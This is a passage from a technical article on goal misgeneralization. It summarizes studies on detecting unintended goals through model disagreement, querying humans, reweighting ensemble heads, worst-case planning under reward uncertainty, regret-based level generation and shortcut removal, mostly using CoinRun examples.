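A more promising approach is to choose models by how they behave. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* compares the text that 38 models wrote in response to 100 open-ended prompts. It measures how well two responses compress together, after adjusting for their length and the characters they contain. Pairs of models whose responses shared less structure also shared fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks, although the relationship was modest. Groups of five models chosen for diversity on this measure gave 11.4 wrong majority answers per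 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for other equally capable groups. Choosing the groups required no labels, but it removed only about a tenth of the wrong majority answers.

When training new models, developers can also vary the architecture and the source of the training data. These variations won't reliably separate two goals if every dataset contains the same coincidence. For example, ten CoinRun agents with different architectures, each trained on levels from a different designer, could all learn to go right if every designer put the coin beside the end wall.

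### Evidence beyond disagreement

The usefulness of disagreement also depends on the question. In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) used six language models to predict how people in 12 countries would answer 60 survey questions. An estimate counted as invalid if it was clearly off by more than 10 percentage points. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, disagreement scored 0.87 at identifying invalid estimates of the difference between two countries, but only 0.71 for estimates of a single country.

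This is probably because some shared errors cancel in a comparison. If all the models overestimate support for a policy by 15 points in both countries, the error doesn't affect their estimates of the difference between the countries. Zerhoudi found that 58% of the variance in the models' errors was shared, and that about two thirds of this shared part was the same in every country. Similarly, if reward models all overrate long answers, their disagreement should be more informative when the answers have the same length.

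But agreement about a difference was far from reliable. When Zerhoudi set aside the 20% of comparisons with the most disagreement, the share of comparisons with a clear verdict that were invalid fell from 63.7% to 54.8%.

Designers can use observed outcomes to correct errors that don't show up as disagreement between models. Zerhoudi used real survey answers from seven countries to estimate the models' shared error on each question, then subtracted it from their predictions for the other five countries. The average error fell from 19.4 to 12.9 points, while the disagreement between the models didn't change. This correction works only when the error carries over from observed cases to new ones. Designers also can't wait to observe outcomes when a single failure would be unacceptable.

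Another option is to inspect the models' internals with probes. In Gorbett and colleagues' experiments, both probes in a pair accepted 9.1% of false claims, compared with 13.3% for the models' own answers. Nearly all of the improvement came from the probes' greater accuracy, since their errors were at least as correlated as the errors in the answers. The probes also had the advantage of labelled training data, which the models answered without. A probe trained only on CoinRun levels with the coin beside the end wall could learn to detect the wall instead of the coin, so it needs labelled examples in which the coin and the wall are apart.

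## What to do when the models disagree

When equally accurate models behave differently in a situation that matters, the training data lack some information about the goal. Designers can get that information from a person or by adding training situations in which the candidate goals conflict. Until they have it, the system can act cautiously.

### Asking which goal the designers meant

If the models' behaviour suggests only a few goals, and a person can recognize them, the easiest response is to ask that person which goal is intended. Armstrong and colleagues tried this in CoinRun, starting with an agent that had trained for 200 million steps on levels with the coin at the right end. They recorded its first 50 steps in each of 50 levels with the coin elsewhere, where it moved mainly right and received no reward. Their diversification method, ACE, used these recordings and the rewarded training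 levels to learn two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right end and one for getting the coin.

One new agent, called prudent, maximized the average of the two rewards. The other, the informed agent, relied on a single answer from a person, who compared a high-scoring image for each candidate reward and picked the one that showed success. The informed agent then trained for another 100,000 steps on the new kind of level, using the chosen reward.

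| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---:|
| Moves right at random | 55.50% |
| Standard | 59.13% |
| Prudent | 65.42% |
| Informed | 71.70% |

With 50,000 test levels, the standard error is about 0.2 points, so the choice of levels can't explain these differences. But there is just one figure for each kind of agent, so we can't tell how much the results would vary with the seed.

The informed agent missed about 31% fewer coins than the standard one, but it still missed 28%. The experiment didn't include an agent trained on displaced coins with the real reward, so it's hard to tell how many of the remaining misses come from an imperfect candidate reward and how many from a lack of skill. At least one level does show a change of goal, because the informed agent goes back for the coin while the standard agent stays stuck at the right wall.

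Two candidate goals also happened to be enough. Choosing among eight would take at least three yes-or-no answers, and the person should be able to reply "neither" because the intended goal may not be among the candidates. The researchers knew both goals in advance, so they could tell that ACE had found the right ones. The result comes from a single environment. The 2023 paper calls ACE proprietary and doesn't explain how it works. Daniels and colleagues later published a training loss under the same name, but they tested it on classification problems.

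### Asking for help during deployment

An agent can also wait to ask until it meets an unfamiliar situation, but it has to recognize such a situation. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let a CoinRun agent hand over individual moves to an expert, a second agent trained on displaced coins. The first agent asked when it was unusually unsure of its next move. This improved its results, but it mostly asked after reaching the right wall and rarely when it met the coin. Asking at random moments worked better, probably because some of those requests came before the agent had passed the coin.

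To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained a controller on the new levels to decide when to call the expert. A controller that saw the screen called for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. A controller that saw only the agent's internal features called for help 6.1% of the time when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent. The features apparently contained little or no information about the coin, although Langosco and colleagues' test with an invisible coin suggests that their agents noticed it slightly.

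All of these signals come from a single agent. If another agent in the set has learned to fetch coins, the two should disagree near the coin, which would be a better moment to ask. Trinh and colleagues didn't test this. The system would also keep needing answers for as long as it runs. An agent that asks at 5% of steps needs ten answers in a 200-step level, whereas the informed agent needed one answer in total.

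### Labelling a few cases

Sometimes the models have learned many rules, or rules that nobody can easily describe. A person can then label some of the cases on which they disagree. Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, use such labels to choose among the heads of one network. Their method, HyRe, starts with equal weights. If head $k$ makes $L_k$ mistakes on the labelled cases, its new weight is

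$$w_k = \frac{e^{-L_k}}{\sum_j e^{-L_j}},$$

and the network's prediction is the weighted average over the heads.

Each mistake divides a head's weight by about 2.7 relative to the others. Suppose 10 of 100 heads follow the intended rule and 90 follow a shortcut. One label for a case where the rule and the shortcut give different answers raises the 10 heads' combined weight from 10% to 23%, and five such labels raise it to 94%. A label for a case on which all the heads agree changes nothing, so HyRe can select the cases where they disagree most for labeling. Counting mistakes also limits the damage from a wrong label, which could almost eliminate a good head if the loss had no upper limit.

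The researchers applied HyRe to reward models with 100 heads, which increased the parameter count by only 0.03%. On RewardBench, a collection of preference datasets, one model's accuracy rose from 84.5% with equal weights to 86.4% with five labels per dataset and 87.2% with ten. Always choosing the best head would have given 90.0%. For a stronger model, a single label lowered accuracy from 87.1% to 86.5%, so one label is probably too few.

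Reweighting can only combine rules that the heads have already learned, so if all the heads share a shortcut, reweighting can't fix the problem, though labels can expose it. When Lee and colleagues reweighted a model towards harmless answers, its accuracy on harmlessness preferences rose from 50.9% to 57.7%, while fine-tuning a model for the same purpose reached 73.3%. But the fine-tuned model scored 32.1% on helpfulness preferences, compared with 64.2% for the reweighted one. On a set of medical images, reweighting did better than fine-tuning when there were four or eight labels, but fine-tuning overtook it as the number grew.

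### Acting cautiously

If nobody can answer in time, the system can look for actions that are acceptable under every candidate goal. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) developed an early form of this for hand-written rewards. Their robot treats the written reward as evidence about the true one, assuming that the written reward leads to good behaviour in the environments the designer had in mind.

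Each reward is a weighted sum of features, such as how much grass a route crosses. Let $w$ be the true weights, $\tilde w$ the written ones, and $\tilde\phi$ the average features of the behaviour that $\tilde w$ produces in training. The model of the designer is

$$P(\tilde w \mid w) \propto e^{\beta\, w \cdot \tilde\phi},$$

where $\beta$ is higher for designers who are better at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible $w$.

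In the experiment, the designer writes a reward for reaching a target across dirt and grass, and the robot later encounters lava. The training map had no lava, so the written reward says nothing about what the true weight on lava is. The robot samples possible weights $w_1, w_2, \dots$ and chooses the route $\xi$ with the best worst-case score,

$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi}\, \min_i\; w_i \cdot \phi(\xi),$$

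where $\phi(\xi)$ are the features of the route. This robot entered lava less often than one that took the written reward literally. The method also helped when the robot had no feature for lava, but less so when the reward depended on a classifier that had never seen any.

The prudent CoinRun agent averages the candidate rewards instead of using the worst case. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this is the same as planning with the mean reward, which ignores how much the candidates differ. The table shows an example with two equally likely candidates.

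| Route | Reward if lava is harmless | Reward if lava is harmful | Average | Worst case |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Through the lava | 10 | −6 | 2 | −6 |
| Around the lava | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Averaging over the models favours the route through the lava, while planning for the worst case among them favours the detour. Averaging was good enough in CoinRun because the agent could try for both the coin and the wall.

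Worst-case planning has a different problem, because its choice depends on where each reward's zero lies. Suppose one candidate gives actions A and B scores of 100 and 101, and another gives them 5 and 3. A has the better worst case. Adding 200 to both of the second candidate's scores doesn't change which action scores higher under that candidate, but now B has the better worst case. The robot therefore has to measure each candidate's scores relative to a common reference point, such as its average behaviour in training.

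A cautious robot also avoids good things it has never seen, such as a pot of gold, and its caution doesn't protect against the intended goal being missing from the candidates. With an ensemble of learned rewards, one badly trained model could block a good action, and adding models makes this more likely. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be essential, so caution is probably best as a temporary measure.

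### Adding situations that separate the goals

Adding situations that distinguish between the possible goals, with correct rewards, removes the ambiguity from the training data. Surprisingly little variety can be enough. When Shah and colleagues spread the coins over the rightmost 20% of each CoinRun level, the agent learned to get coins anywhere in the level.

Designers may not know which situations to add. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study training methods that search for them by using regret, which is how far a policy falls short of the best possible reward in a level. If $V(\pi;\theta)$ is the expected reward of policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$, its regret is

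$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta).$$

Ordinary training maximizes average reward over a fixed mix of levels, while minimax-regret training minimizes the policy's largest regret in any level.

If displaced coins are rare, ordinary training may never correct an agent that ignores them, because ignoring them barely lowers its average reward. But the agent's largest regret can be close to the full reward for a level, so minimax-regret training would concentrate on the levels where it fails.

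The researchers prove that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best minimax score has an average reward within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible on every mix of the available levels. In the basic version of the theorem, the policy can see which level it is in. An ideal policy then has no regret in any level, so a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best score has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in each one.

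Real methods only approximate this. Those in the experiments store the levels with the highest estimated regret and train on them repeatedly, and one also edits stored levels to make new ones. In mazes where the cheese was usually in a corner, ordinary training taught agents to seek the cheese only when about 10% of levels were distinguishing, while all the regret-based methods succeeded with 1%. The method with editing did best when given the exact maximum reward for each level, and then worked well in all three test environments even when only 0.001% of levels were distinguishing.

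Without that knowledge, the methods estimate regret by comparing the policy's current reward with the highest reward any agent has achieved in that level during training. If no agent has ever got the coin in a level, the estimated regret there is zero, even if the coin is within easy reach. In a game with keys and chests, where high rewards were rare on distinguishing levels, the editing method with this estimate did worse than ordinary training. Disagreement between models might help in such cases by identifying levels where the regret estimate is too low.

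If the original mix contains no distinguishing levels, the search can succeed only by creating some through its edits. The reward must also be correct in the added situations. That's easy to ensure in CoinRun, but if human evaluators overlook subtle bugs in code, training on more code with such bugs would reinforce the wrong goal.

### Comparing the costs

| Response | Human input | Lost performance | Further training |
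|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between goals | One answer for two candidates | Little, if the intended goal is a candidate | 0.05% of the original steps in CoinRun |
| Ask during deployment | Answers for as long as the system runs | Delays | None |
| Reweight the models | About 5 to 10 labels per new setting | Limited to rules the models have learned | None |
| Act cautiously | None | Avoids good unfamiliar options | None if the system can plan with several rewards |
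| Add training situations | Correct rewards in those situations | Usually little | Often a full retraining |

In CoinRun, the prudent agent did 6.3 percentage points worse without the one answer that the informed agent had, so it usually makes sense to ask first. Labels are better when the rules are hard to describe. Caution is most useful when a mistake would be irreversible and an answer would come too late. Retraining is easiest to justify when situations that distinguish between the possible goals will be common in deployment, because a cautious system would keep giving up useful actions and one that asks for help would keep interrupting people.

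### Measuring again after a fix

Training a model not to use one shortcut can make it rely more on another. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, trained classifiers to tell city cars from country cars. The background and a nearby object, such as a stop sign or a cow, usually matched the type of car. Accuracy dropped by 14.6 points when only the background was misleading and by 11.3 points when only the object was. A training method that used labels for the background reduced the background drop to 4.2 points but increased the object drop to 26.9.

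*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) explains this with a simple model in which each feature adds a fixed weight for or against the correct answer. Suppose the intended feature has a weight of 3, the background 2 and the object 4. When only the object is misleading, the total is $3 + 2 - 4 = 1$, and the model is right. If a fix removes the background's influence, the total becomes $3 - 4 = -1$, and the model is wrong. When both are misleading, the same fix raises the total from $-3$ to $-1$, but the model is still wrong. In this model, removing a shortcut never lowers accuracy on the worst group of inputs, but it can lower accuracy on other groups.

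Real networks behaved similarly. One set of bird photographs had two shortcuts, the background and a watermark. Removing reliance on the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on pictures where only the watermark was misleading. On artificial pictures with eight shortcuts, Alavi removed reliance on four, and accuracy fell by 42.4 percentage points on pictures where only the other four were misleading.

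A test that only counts changed answers can miss shortcuts. With all eight shortcuts present, changing one at a time rarely changed the network's answer, because the other seven outweighed it. Counting changed answers found no shortcuts in three of five runs, while measuring changes in the network's scores found all eight. Designers should therefore record scores as well as answers, and change several features together.

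When designers add the new levels may also affect which goal the models learn. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, reversing the order of two training goals that shared a feature could greatly change what the agent ended up pursuing. Models that train on the added levels from the start may therefore differ from models that see them only at the end, so designers should train the new sample of models with the same procedure as the model they will deploy. They also need to score the added levels separately when checking accuracy, because a good average can hide failures on them. The new test should then use other situations that distinguish the goals, in case the models have learned only the added levels.
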